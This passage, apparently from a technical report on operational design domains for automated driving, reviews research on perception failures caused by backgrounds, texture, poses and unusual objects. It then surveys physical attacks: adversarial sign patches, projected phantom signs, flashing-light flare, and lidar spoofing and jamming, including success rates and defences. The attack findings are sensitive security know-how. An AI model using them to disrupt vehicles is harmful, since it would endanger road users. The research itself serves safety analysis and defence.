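Researchers who study image recognition can change one property of an image, such as what is behind a pedestrian, and compare the results, a test that the crash records lack. Rain, time of day and road type stay the same, so an ODD description would be identical for both versions. If the recognition output changes, the cause is either something the description omits or the editing itself.

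In the notation used earlier, *a* is the attribute combination and *u* the unlisted factor, and such an experiment estimates the difference

$$\Delta = P(\text{error} \mid a, u) - P(\text{error} \mid a, \text{not } u)$$

The factor adds P(*u* | *a*) × Δ to the error rate for that combination, where P(*u* | *a*) is how often the factor occurs on real roads. Editing images measures Δ but not P(*u* | *a*).

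Most early experiments used pictures of animals and household objects to test classifiers, which are networks that give one label to a whole photograph. These experiments still matter for driving because developers often build detectors on top of such classifiers.

### How a background becomes evidence

A spurious correlation is a link between some property and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that recognises people in front of buildings but fails in front of park landscapes. This could happen if a shuttle developer recorded shopping streets at noon and the park at dawn, when it was almost empty. Building fronts would then predict pedestrians in the training data, and the network would learn to use them to detect people.

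Suppose the network adds up its evidence for "pedestrian", converts the total *x* into a score, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and reports a pedestrian when the score is above 0.5. A clearly visible person adds 3 to the total and a half-hidden person adds 0.5, while a building behind the person adds 1 and trees subtract 1. The clearly visible person scores 0.98 in front of the building and 0.88 in front of the trees, so the network detects her in both places. The half-hidden person scores 0.82 in front of the building but 0.38 in front of the trees, so the network misses her only in front of the trees.

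The PAS 1883 taxonomy lists buildings and vegetation but has no attribute for which of them is behind a pedestrian. Ordinary testing may also miss this factor, because developers commonly split one collection of recordings into training and test sets, and the same correlation then holds in both.

### Texture against shape

In the best-known of these experiments, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software to repaint photographs so that, for example, a cat kept its outline but had an elephant's skin. They tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image patch by patch, trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They made 1,280 repainted images from 16 classes, using only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture,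 they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure for ResNet-50, a standard CNN, was 22.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so texture no longer helped identify the object. The network's share of shape answers rose to 81%. Training on both repainted and ordinary photographs also improved an object detector built on the network, from 70.7 to 75.1 on a standard 100-point measure. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data, and a developer could reduce it without changing the ODD.

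Later researchers dispute what the test measured. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting covered both the object and the background, which gave the texture far more area. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have made them favour shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the first objection, since erasing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as retraining on repainted pictures had.

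The measured preference for shape or texture also depends on the scoring. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested many ImageNet-trained CNNs on the repainted images. When the networks could give any answer they had learned, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. When the scoring allowed only a few preselected classes, the same networks named the shape in 20% of cases and the texture in 30%. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, the share naming the shape was therefore about 16% under the first scoring and 40% under the second.

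Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes such as an ear or a wheel. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76%, the same network with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and a newer CNN, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%. "Texture bias" may therefore be the wrong name for the older networks' dependence on small local details, which was much greater than people's. Better training has removed most of that gap.

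Vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model, also rely more on shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) measured shape shares of 53% to 74% when such models were asked to choose a class. Rewording the prompt was enough to move one model's share between 49% and 72%. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the models date from the time of GPT-4V and the tests used the disputed repainted images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks with conventional training still mostly follow texture, and that adding language to the training shifts them towards shape.

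Driving networks appear to need both shape and texture information. *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports that, on simulated street scenes, networks given shape and colour and networks given texture and colour had complementary strengths, and that shape mattered most at the edges of objects. Images on a surface can still mislead a detector. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) gives an example in which the detector YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the most specific value PAS 1883 has for that wall is "building", which does not record the art.

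### Backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. One version used backgrounds from photographs of the same class, and the other used backgrounds from a random class. Both versions had cut edges, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects the background's content. ResNet-50 correctly classified 82.3% of images with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those with random-class backgrounds, a gap of 6 points. The gap for four other ImageNet-trained networks ranged from about 8 to 14 points.

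ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the untouched photographs. Cutting, pasting and switching to a different background of the same class therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, more than twice the drop caused by a mismatched background. Comparing the untouched photographs directly with the random-background ones would have overstated the background effect as 20 points.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network trained on the nine classes assign the object to the background's class. That figure differs from the average gap because the search selected backgrounds that cause errors, whereas a road user normally appears in front of whatever is there.

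Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, repeated the experiment with degrees of mismatch on 35 models, including CNNs, newer transformer networks and vision-language models. They removed objects and filled in the gaps to make 1,137 empty scenes, then inserted objects from 918 classes. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the best-matched and worst-matched pairs of object and scene. The decline appeared in every model and remained when they controlled for the inserted object's size and position and for visible seams around it.

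These figures aren't directly comparable with the gaps from 2020, because the classes are finer and the comparison is between extremes. They do give good reason to think that networks still depend on background after six years of improvement. The effect also varied by scene. As the mismatch grew, accuracy mainly fell with natural backgrounds, but it rose with a minority of backgrounds, more often human-made settings. It is therefore uncertain how much city streets would cause the problem.

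Bersch and colleagues calculated the mismatch from the networks' weights, by comparing the numbers that represent each class. When they instead used WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings, accuracy followed a qualitatively different curve. The choice of measure therefore matters for anyone hoping to add backgrounds to an ODD. If people rank unusual backgrounds by meaning, the most difficult ones might not come first.

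### Unusual poses and pasted objects

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed the orientation of objects in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light, on a plain background. In ordinary views, the Inception-v3 classifier was right 83% of the time. When they chose the position and rotation at random, the median accuracy across the 30 objects was about 3%. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly classified pose could produce an error. Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, 75.5% also caused errors in YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs.

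Changing brightness, which an ODD does include, typically shifted accuracy by only about 2 points, but accuracy was already so low that darkness could hardly reduce it further. The 3% is also a poor guide to performance on roads, because random rotation turns most vehicles onto their sides, noses or roofs, while real ones are nearly always on their wheels. Exceptions such as an overturned truck across a lane are rare, but they are among the most important objects for an automated vehicle to detect.

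*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) found that most networks and vision-language models of that year were still brittle when objects appeared in unusual poses, but Gemini 1.5 showed excellent robustness. People also did well, but their accuracy fell to the level of the networks when they saw the picture only briefly. A vehicle at motorway speed must also recognize objects quickly, so an accurate but slow model would not solve the problem.

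Pasting an object into an image can change how a detector labels the rest of the scene. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) moved a cut-out elephant around a photograph of a living room. The detector sometimes missed the elephant or labelled it a chair, and it sometimes stopped detecting a cup or a book elsewhere in the room. They then slid pasted objects across 29 images and compared the detector's boxes for the original contents before and after. With a loose matching rule, about 21% of positions changed the result. Among positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections, the figure was 4.5%.

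Most of the effect therefore came from objects hiding one another, which is a familiar difficulty and provides little evidence about the effect of odd contents. The remaining 4.5% may be a real effect of one object on another at a distance, but Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp edges of a pasted object are unlike anything in the training pictures.

### Streets without cars

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, ran the most useful of the older experiments for driving. They studied segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel a class such as road, sidewalk or sky. They erased one object at a time from photographs, filled the hole with plausible texture, and checked whether the labels elsewhere changed. They scored the labels by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by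 the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1.

Erasing a car noticeably changed the road's IoU in 21% of cases and the sidewalk's in 22%. In one example, the network labelled part of an empty road as sidewalk. Cars are on roads much more often than on sidewalks, and the network probably uses this spurious correlation to help tell the two grey surfaces apart.

Erasing objects could have left traces that confused the network, and Shetty and colleagues address this concern in two ways. First, they found that for each class, only a few particular objects caused errors when removed, whereas traces of editing should have caused errors whichever object was removed. Second, they compared unedited photographs, 258 with cars and 149 without.

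| Training | Road IoU, cars present | Road IoU, no cars | Sidewalk IoU, cars present | Sidewalk IoU, no cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| With erased objects added | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The second comparison uses unedited photographs, but streets without cars may also be narrower, older or less clearly marked. The two comparisons together are stronger evidence than either alone, because the edited pictures keep the street the same and the unedited ones have no artifacts. Training on pictures with objects erased reduced the share of affected cases to 9% for roads and 14% for sidewalks. It closed only part of the gap on the unedited photographs, which suggests that cars were not the only reason for that gap.

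Traffic density is a related ODD attribute, but it describes a stretch of road. The network responds to a car in the image, which may be parked. An ODD that allows "at most medium" traffic also allows an empty street, but a test team looking for difficult conditions would probably choose a crowded one.

### Simulated pedestrians

In simulation, researchers can put different pedestrians in the same spot on the same street, which is hard to do with real photographs. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with one type of pedestrian and one kind of weather in each run. Detection generally got worse as fog thickened. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but the detector always did worse on children than on adults.

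The result for skin tone is weak evidence about real people. CARLA's figures are almost fully clothed, so only the face and hands show skin, and the experimenters chose figures in similar clothes to compare. A simulator may also poorly reproduce how well real cameras expose dark skin at night. The result for children is more plausible because it has an obvious cause. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall in the image as an adult of 1.76 metres at 32 metres, and detectors generally perform worse on people who appear smaller.

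Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, offer a way to test whether size in the picture explains the whole difference. They recorded 24,424 appearances of pedestrians in one CARLA town, with the distance, visible share, number of pixels and position in the picture for each. To compare two of the simulator's pedestrian figures, they paired every appearance of one with the most similar appearance of the other, discarded poor matches and averaged the difference in IoU across the remaining pairs.

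Suppose figure A averages 0.60 and figure B 0.70, but A stood farther away. If the difference is only 0.01 among pairs matched for distance, then distance explains nearly all of the 0.10 gap, and collecting more pictures of A would waste money. Gannamaneni and colleagues did find differences between figures, but the figure itself was the cause in only some cases. Their matching can remove only the influences they recorded. They did not record the contrast between a coat and the wall behind it, so a difference that remains after matching might still come from that contrast.

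If children remain harder to detect after such matching, their case counts as "too coarse", because an ODD could divide pedestrians by age or height. If the difference disappears, the cause is the number of pixels on the person, which depends on distance and the camera as much as on whether the person is a child or an adult.

### Unusual objects on the road

A detector with a fixed list of classes has no label for a sofa in the road. Datasets such as LostAndFound and CODA contain real street scenes with unusual objects, for testing whether detectors detect them at all. Newer "open-vocabulary" detectors take a written prompt instead of a fixed list, so a user can search for any object with a general prompt such as "object".

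Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, compared both types of detector. They took 179 LostAndFound images with one labelled object each and used an image generator to replace that object with strange, invented ones based on random dictionary words. The table shows the share of objects that each detector missed.

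| Detector and prompt | Real objects missed | Generated objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, fixed classes | 79% | 38% |
| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 26% | 49% |
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 14% | 16% |
| Grounding DINO, "something on the street" | 44% | 54% |

Unusual objects are much less of a problem for the best newer detector than for the older one, though 14% is still far too many for a vehicle. Grounding DINO achieved that figure at a very low score threshold of 0.1, where it also produced more than ten unmatched boxes per image. Many of those boxes may have marked real but unlabelled things, but a vehicle can't brake for all of them. Changing the wording of the prompt also tripled the share of real objects missed, and no ODD has an attribute for prompt wording.

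Misses depended more on the scene and the object's position in it than on what the object was. The same scenes repeatedly caused misses whichever object the generator inserted, and real objects in those scenes tended to be missed too, which makes an artifact of the generator a less likely explanation. These results also suggest that listing more permitted or forbidden objects in the ODD would not address the main difficulty.

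Detection did better in a much larger test, *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts obstacles into the vehicle's path in recorded driving images and checks whether driving models, which turn images directly into driving decisions, react. An ordinary detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of about 51,000 images, but the driving models often failed to respond. Those that work from single frames also failed to brake for real stationary vehicles. Poor editing is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. As in several of the recalls, an object can be detected without changing what the vehicle does.

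### From an effect in an image to a failure on the road

None of these experiments measured how often its factor occurs in traffic, and frequency can reverse the factors' order of importance. For example, if an overturned truck raises the chance of a miss by 80 percentage points but appears in one frame in a million, it adds 0.00008 points to the average error rate. If an empty street raises the chance of an error by 5 points and makes up a quarter of all frames, it adds 1.25 points. The truck may still be more dangerous, because missing it could kill someone, while a small error in locating a kerb often does no harm.

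Single images also don't show how long an error lasts. At ten frames a second, a detector has ten chances each second to find a pedestrian. If each frame had an independent 20% chance of a miss, the detector would miss the pedestrian in all ten about once in ten million times. Backgrounds change as the car and the pedestrian move, so errors that depend on the background may well disappear within a few frames. But a child's height and the pattern on a coat stay the same in every frame, so if one of them caused the first miss, it could also cause the next nine.

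## Staged tests with patches, projections, flashing lights and false lidar returns

Security researchers have placed altered signs, projected pictures, flashing lights and lasers in front of working sensors, and sometimes in front of whole cars. They have tested whether a real camera would record the change and how long the resulting error would last in traffic, neither of which an edited image can show. Most of these tests are attacks, in which the researchers design the interference to cause an error.

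Such interference matters for ODDs because, like image editing, it leaves the attribute values unchanged. If a network recognises a stop sign without a sticker but misses it with one, the first scene lies inside its competence region and the second outside, although both have the same ODD labels. The tests again measure Δ but not the factor's frequency, P(*u* | *a*). The frequency of an attack depends on whether anyone chooses to carry it out, so a developer can't estimate it reliably by recording more traffic. Attackers also search for the most damaging change, so a high success rate for their best design is a poor guide to the effect of chance scratches, dirt and reflections.

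### Printed patches and altered signs

In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues described how to print patterns that make a neural network overlook a traffic sign or detect a false one. Researchers call such a pattern an adversarial patch, because a program computes it to cause an error. An attacker would rarely have access to a carmaker's network, so a realistic test is to compute the patch on one network and try it on another.

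Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, collected the published results of such tests for Eykholt's method and two later ones. The three methods had hidden signs from other networks in 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% of cases, in order of publication. Wang and colleagues then reproduced the methods and tried them on four production cars from best-selling US brands, model year 2023 or 2024. They ran the tests in easy conditions, on sunny afternoons in an empty rooftop car park, with the cars approaching at 5 mph from about 50 metres.

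One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs and one both, which made five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three methods, each using patches computed on two research networks, gave 30 combinations. The cars recognised the untouched signs in every run. The patch hid the sign in all three runs for two combinations and in none for the other 28. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition. One of them used Eykholt's method, which had the lowest published success rate of the three, while the method with the highest rate failed on every car. Laboratory success rates therefore did not predict which method would work best in these tests.

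Three runs per combination can't rule out a moderate success rate, since a patch that works 40% of the time will fail all three runs in about one case in five. But all 84 runs across the 28 combinations failed, so it is unlikely that many of these patches worked that often.

Sign memory may partly explain why patches work less well on cars than in the laboratory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each of four parked cars for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops a lost object within three seconds. To work against a car with sign memory, a patch has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the patch has an independent 90% chance of working at each, the sign stays hidden for the whole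 approach only 35% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied this stricter standard to earlier attacks, some with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it resisted all six patches on its stop sign, and the only car that any patch fooled had it. The production networks may differ too much from the research networks on which the patches worked. The low speed could also have helped, because a slower car has more chances to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph.

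### Projected and briefly displayed images

Memory has the opposite effect on false signs, because the car stores a sign after a single detection. If a false sign had a 10% chance of being detected at each of the same ten moments, the car would store it in 65% of approaches.

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested "phantoms", false objects made only of light on a surface. They used a Tesla Model X, with two generations of hardware, and a car with a Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns the driver but doesn't steer or brake. They inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a screen that stood in for a digital billboard. Showing the sign for 125 milliseconds was enough to make Tesla's Autopilot stop the car in the middle of the road. Longer displays were more reliable, and with a screen two metres in front of the car, the Tesla recognised every stop sign shown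 for more than 416 milliseconds. A pedestrian projected onto a closed road made the Tesla brake from 18 to 14 mph, and the Mobileye issued false notifications in response to projected signs.

These results came from tests of whole vehicles, and additional sensors did not prevent them. The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which could have detected a pedestrian where there was only light on the road. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for a camera detection that no other sensor confirms. The policy is defensible, because a car that waited for radar to confirm every pedestrian would hit the ones that radar misses. Combining sensors reduces false detections only if the developer accepts more missed detections, and it may not help at all with a stop sign, because radar can't read the sign.

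Nassi and colleagues also built a countermeasure that uses only the camera. Four small networks analyse a detected object's light, context, surface and depth, and a fifth model combines their outputs. On the test images, it caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real object. People who already knew what a phantom looks like chose the four properties, so the countermeasure deals with one unlisted factor after someone has discovered it. Carmakers have replaced much of their software since 2020, so these tests do not establish how a current Tesla would respond.

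Phantoms can easily occur without an attacker. Advertisements show life-size people, shop windows contain screens, and the street art that a detector labelled as a bus had no hostile purpose. The PAS 1883 taxonomy has no attribute for such pictures, and adding more building types to it would not isolate them.

### Flashing emergency lights

An ambulance's emergency lights are a normal part of traffic, but they can disturb a detector. After sixteen crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, Feldman, Shams and colleagues looked for a possible cause in the camera images (*PaniCar*, 2025). They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to record a white Honda Civic with red and blue lights on its roof. The lights were off for 15 seconds and on for 15. They then ran four widely used open-source detectors on the video.

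The detectors' confidence that a car was present stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, at times dropping below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In an extreme pair of frames, one detector scored the same car at 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Feldman and colleagues found similar fluctuations with cameras from six other driver-assistance systems.

A second measurement strengthens the case that the lights caused the dips. Feldman and colleagues used a light sensor to measure a set of blue lights, whose brightness rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. The confidence scores of all four detectors fluctuated at the same rate, but not when the lights were off. The likely mechanism is flare, light scattered inside the lens, which changes the car's colours in the image by an amount that varies with each flash.

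The effect also depended on the type of light. Faster R-CNN, one of the four detectors, still scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of frames with blue lights, but scored it below 0.4 in 20% of frames with red and blue lights. An ODD that permits emergency vehicles would not normally distinguish between the two sets of lights.

Darkness made the problem worse. Feldman and colleagues filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away as daylight faded. Confidence stayed high in daylight with the lights on and in darkness with the lights off. In darkness with the lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.59, compared with 0.95 in bright light. A developer who tested night driving and emergency vehicles separately could miss this, but would probably find it by testing an emergency vehicle at night with its lights on.

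The special vehicles attribute in PAS 1883 is too coarse because it does not separate vehicles with flashing lights from those without. A more detailed ODD would help in this case, because dividing the vehicles this way would isolate flashing lights as a factor.

It is also evidence against relying on broad data collection to capture such details by chance. Feldman and colleagues examined a public collection of 100,000 driving images from Berkeley and found that the roughly 27,500 taken at night included no emergency vehicles with their lights on. Such vehicles are rare in any one recording, but most drivers will eventually encounter one.

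These results do not establish why the crashes happened. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detectors, so they tested open-source networks trained on general photographs. The dips in confidence were also intermittent. Even with red and blue lights, Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.4 in four frames out of five, which should give a vehicle many chances to detect a parked fire engine. Tracking software is partly meant to bridge such gaps, but the three trackers that Feldman and colleagues added to Faster R-CNN did not make up for its lost detections. A production system with something like the sign memory described above might do better. Feldman and colleagues also recommend investigating why the cars' radar did not detect the emergency vehicles.

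Removing flare can make an image clearer to people without making it a better input for a network. Feldman and colleagues tried four existing flare-removal methods on videos of real emergency vehicles. With the best of these, the Faster R-CNN detector's average confidence was 0.59, slightly below its 0.63 on the unprocessed videos. They then added artificial flashing lights to the Berkeley night images and retrained the detector on the whole collection, which raised its average confidence to 0.80. Adding their own flare-removal network raised it only to 0.81. The original detector had been trained on general photographs, so some of the improvement may have come from the driving images rather than the added lights. Retraining alone, however, lowered the average confidence of another detector, SSD, from 0.49 to 0.40.

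### False and missing lidar returns

A lidar works by timing its own laser pulses, so an outside laser can interfere with the measurement, either by adding points where there is no object or by overwhelming the real returns so that an object's points disappear. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested both effects on nine lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*.

Earlier researchers mostly used a single older model, the Velodyne VLP-16, and assumed that an attacker could draw a chosen shape, such as a car, in its point cloud. Sato and colleagues did this at distances of up to ten metres, with more than 6,000 false points, but only on the VLP-16. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which prevents an attacker from placing points precisely. An attacker can remove real points without such precision, and this still worked on several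 newer sensors, although the number of points lost ranged from 28 on one to about 206,000 on another.

Sato and colleagues next calculated how false points would affect detectors, by adding simulated vehicles to recorded point clouds. They used one detector design, PointPillars, trained on five different datasets. With the timing variation they had measured on newer lidars, the average share of false vehicles that the detector accepted was:

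| Training data | False vehicles accepted |
|---|---|
| Apollo (private dataset) | 10% |
| Waymo | 16% |
| KITTI | 30% |
| Lyft | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% |

The five networks had the same architecture and could have had the same ODD, but the difference in their training data was enough to move the boundary of the competence region a long way. The networks trained on Lyft and nuScenes data could detect a vehicle from as few as ten points. That sensitivity probably helps them detect distant or partly hidden cars, but it also makes them classify scattered false points as a vehicle.

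Most of the earlier tests used stationary sensors or very slow vehicles. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane on a private road. They interfered with the lidar from the roadside, starting when the car was about 110 metres away. The table gives the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The car travelled at 60 km/h in the runs with interference.

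| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, normal | Livox Horizon, interference | Hesai AT128, normal | Hesai AT128, interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

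With interference, the pedestrian disappeared almost completely from the Livox Horizon's view until the car was about 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h before any allowance for reaction time. The result for the Hesai AT128, which marks its pulses with a signature, is less clear. Between 20 and 30 metres, its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without interference. In the last ten metres it missed the pedestrian less often with interference, which is probably noise, since Sato and colleagues made only four runs at each speed. The "attack success rate" would therefore exaggerate the effect at short range if read without the normal miss rate.

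In these drives the detector did not control the car. Sato and colleagues separately tested a small autonomous vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Normally it stopped seven metres before an inflatable car the size of an SUV. With interference, it failed to detect the inflatable car and hit it at a test speed of up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a nonexistent wall and stayed there as long as the interference continued.

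The collision shows that losing lidar points can affect a whole vehicle, but it is weak evidence about neural networks. The vehicle had an older lidar and detected objects by grouping nearby points with a fixed rule, without a neural network. Even a good network might not have helped, because most of the inflatable car's points were missing. A patch, by contrast, leaves the stop sign readable, so a better network could still recognise it. A robotaxi with cameras and radar would have other evidence of the obstacle, although its software would have to decide which sensor to rely on.

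Some recent defences take that evidence from outside the point cloud. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that once interference has scrambled the points, the false ones are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, so it proposes reconstructing the scene from the full waveform of the laser signal. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, studied vehicles that calculate their position by matching successive lidar scans. False points can shift that position even in cities and indoor spaces, where earlier attacks often failed because there were many real features to match. Their defence compares the result with readings from the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure its motion and do not respond to lasers. In their tests, this detected the interference and reduced the position error.

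### Whether attacks belong in an ODD

One view is that these tests reveal weaknesses that ordinary traffic could also trigger. This is convincing for emergency lights, which vehicles encounter without any attacker, and for pictures of people and vehicles, which are common on streets. It also has some force for lidar, because manufacturers introduced varied pulse timing and signatures to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another, so they evidently considered accidental interference a practical problem. A vehicle in dense traffic may encounter many other lidars, though their stray pulses will be far less concentrated than a laser aimed at its sensor.

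The argument is much weaker for adversarial patches. Graffiti and stickers are common on signs, but a program has to search for a pattern that reliably hides a sign. Even patterns found this way failed in 28 of the 30 combinations on production cars. Dirt is unlikely to often produce a more effective pattern by chance.

The opposing view is that attacks are a security matter and that an ODD was never meant to describe them. An ODD lists conditions that a developer can plan for, but an attacker can study any list and choose something outside it. Adding "stickers on signs" as an attribute would not set a useful limit, because the harm depends on the exact pattern. A developer also can't test a representative sample of attacks, as it can for rainfall, because attackers adapt to defences.

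Engineers analyze safety and security with separate procedures. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied both to camera-based perception in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. The safety analysis in ISO 26262 rates how severe a harm would be, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation, and whether a person could still prevent the harm. The security analysis in ISO/SAE 21434 rates the impact of an attack and how feasible it is. Exposure corresponds roughly to P(*u* | *a*), and feasibility replaces exposure when that frequency depends on an attacker's choice.

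Pavlitska and colleagues found that a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input was a serious problem under both procedures. In one example, which they rated as a high security risk, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road. They based their ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data. The exercise shows that a developer can leave attacks out of the ODD without ignoring them, as long as someone carries out the second analysis.

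If an ODD excludes attacks by stating that nobody is interfering with the sensors, the vehicle has to monitor that condition while driving. This may be possible for some lidar interference, as the comparison with inertial sensors suggests. It is much harder for a patch that hides a sign, because a vehicle that has not detected the sign has no obvious reason to check it for a patch.

It is also more useful to divide the cases by whether a factor occurs without an attacker than by intent, which is not a property of the scene. A stop sign in a billboard advertisement produces the same pixels whether a hacker inserted it or a road-safety campaign paid for it. Computed patches and aimed lasers practically never occur without an attacker, but emergency lights and printed pictures do, and a developer should test for those as part of ordinary safety work, even if the ODD excludes them.

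The replies to Feldman and colleagues show how easily the two groups are confused. NHTSA treated the finding as a performance issue and said it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws. Feldman and colleagues had described an attacker who switches on such lights to disrupt passing cars, but their main case was an emergency vehicle parked in the road with its lights on.

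## Comparisons across cameras, windshields, lidars and image processing

Two cars of the same model can record the same street differently. One may have slightly uneven glass in front of its camera, a camera that points half a degree lower, or newer software for turning sensor readings into images. Both cars would have the same ODD description, but a network that works well in one might work less well in the other.

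### What can change on the way to the network

Light reaches most forward-facing cameras through the windshield, which is two curved sheets of glass with a layer of plastic between them. Small variations in its thickness and curvature blur the picture or shift parts of it, and the lens adds some blur. After the sensor captures the image, an image signal processor adjusts brightness, reconstructs colours, reduces noise and sharpens edges. Some systems also compress the result. A lidar's data similarly depend on its beams, its position and its internal software, or firmware.

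| Stage | What can change | Effect on the network's input |
|---|---|---|
| Windshield | Thickness, curvature, tension in the glass | Blur; straight lines bend |
| Lens | Focus, field of view | Blur that varies across the picture; objects change size |
| Camera mounting | Height, angle | Objects appear elsewhere in the picture |
| Image processor | Exposure, colour, noise reduction, sharpening | Different numbers for the same light |
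| Compression | Strength | Fine, faint detail disappears |
| Lidar beams | Number and spacing | More or fewer points on each object |
| Lidar intensity | Scale for the strength of a return | A different brightness for the same surface |
| Lidar mounting | Height, angle | Different gaps and shadows in the point cloud |
| Lidar firmware | Rules for discarding weak returns | Points appear or vanish |

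PAS 1883 has no attributes for a car's cameras, windshield, lidars or image processing. Unlike an unusual background, these stay with the car. Suppose one windshield in a hundred is poor enough to raise the share of misread signs from 2% to 12%. The fleet's average is then only 2.1%, which hides the problem, but each affected car misreads 12% of signs on every drive. If a developer tests ten cars, there is a 90% chance that none has a poor windshield.

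### Simulated windshields

Wolf (2025) explains in *Safeguarding AI-based autonomous driving against distribution shifts induced by wavefront aberrations* that windshield blur used to be harmless to ordinary car cameras because it was narrower than one pixel. Developers now want telephoto cameras that can recognise distant objects on motorways, but these also magnify the blur.

Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, simulated how optical aberrations from a windshield affect two networks. Wolf worked at Volkswagen and Kapoor at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. Light from a distant point arrives as an almost flat wave, but uneven glass delays some parts of the wave more than others. The simulation describes the windshield with a map of these differences, W(x, y). From this map and the size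 of the camera's aperture, they calculated the point spread function, the small spot that the camera would record for a single point of light. Replacing every point of a clear picture with that spot gives the picture the camera would record through the glass.

Each map combined three standard shapes: defocus and two forms of astigmatism, in which the glass focuses light differently in different directions. The amount of each shape varied between minus one and plus one wavelength of light, so every combination represented a different windshield. Measurements of a real windshield showed that the simulation reproduced its blur well enough.

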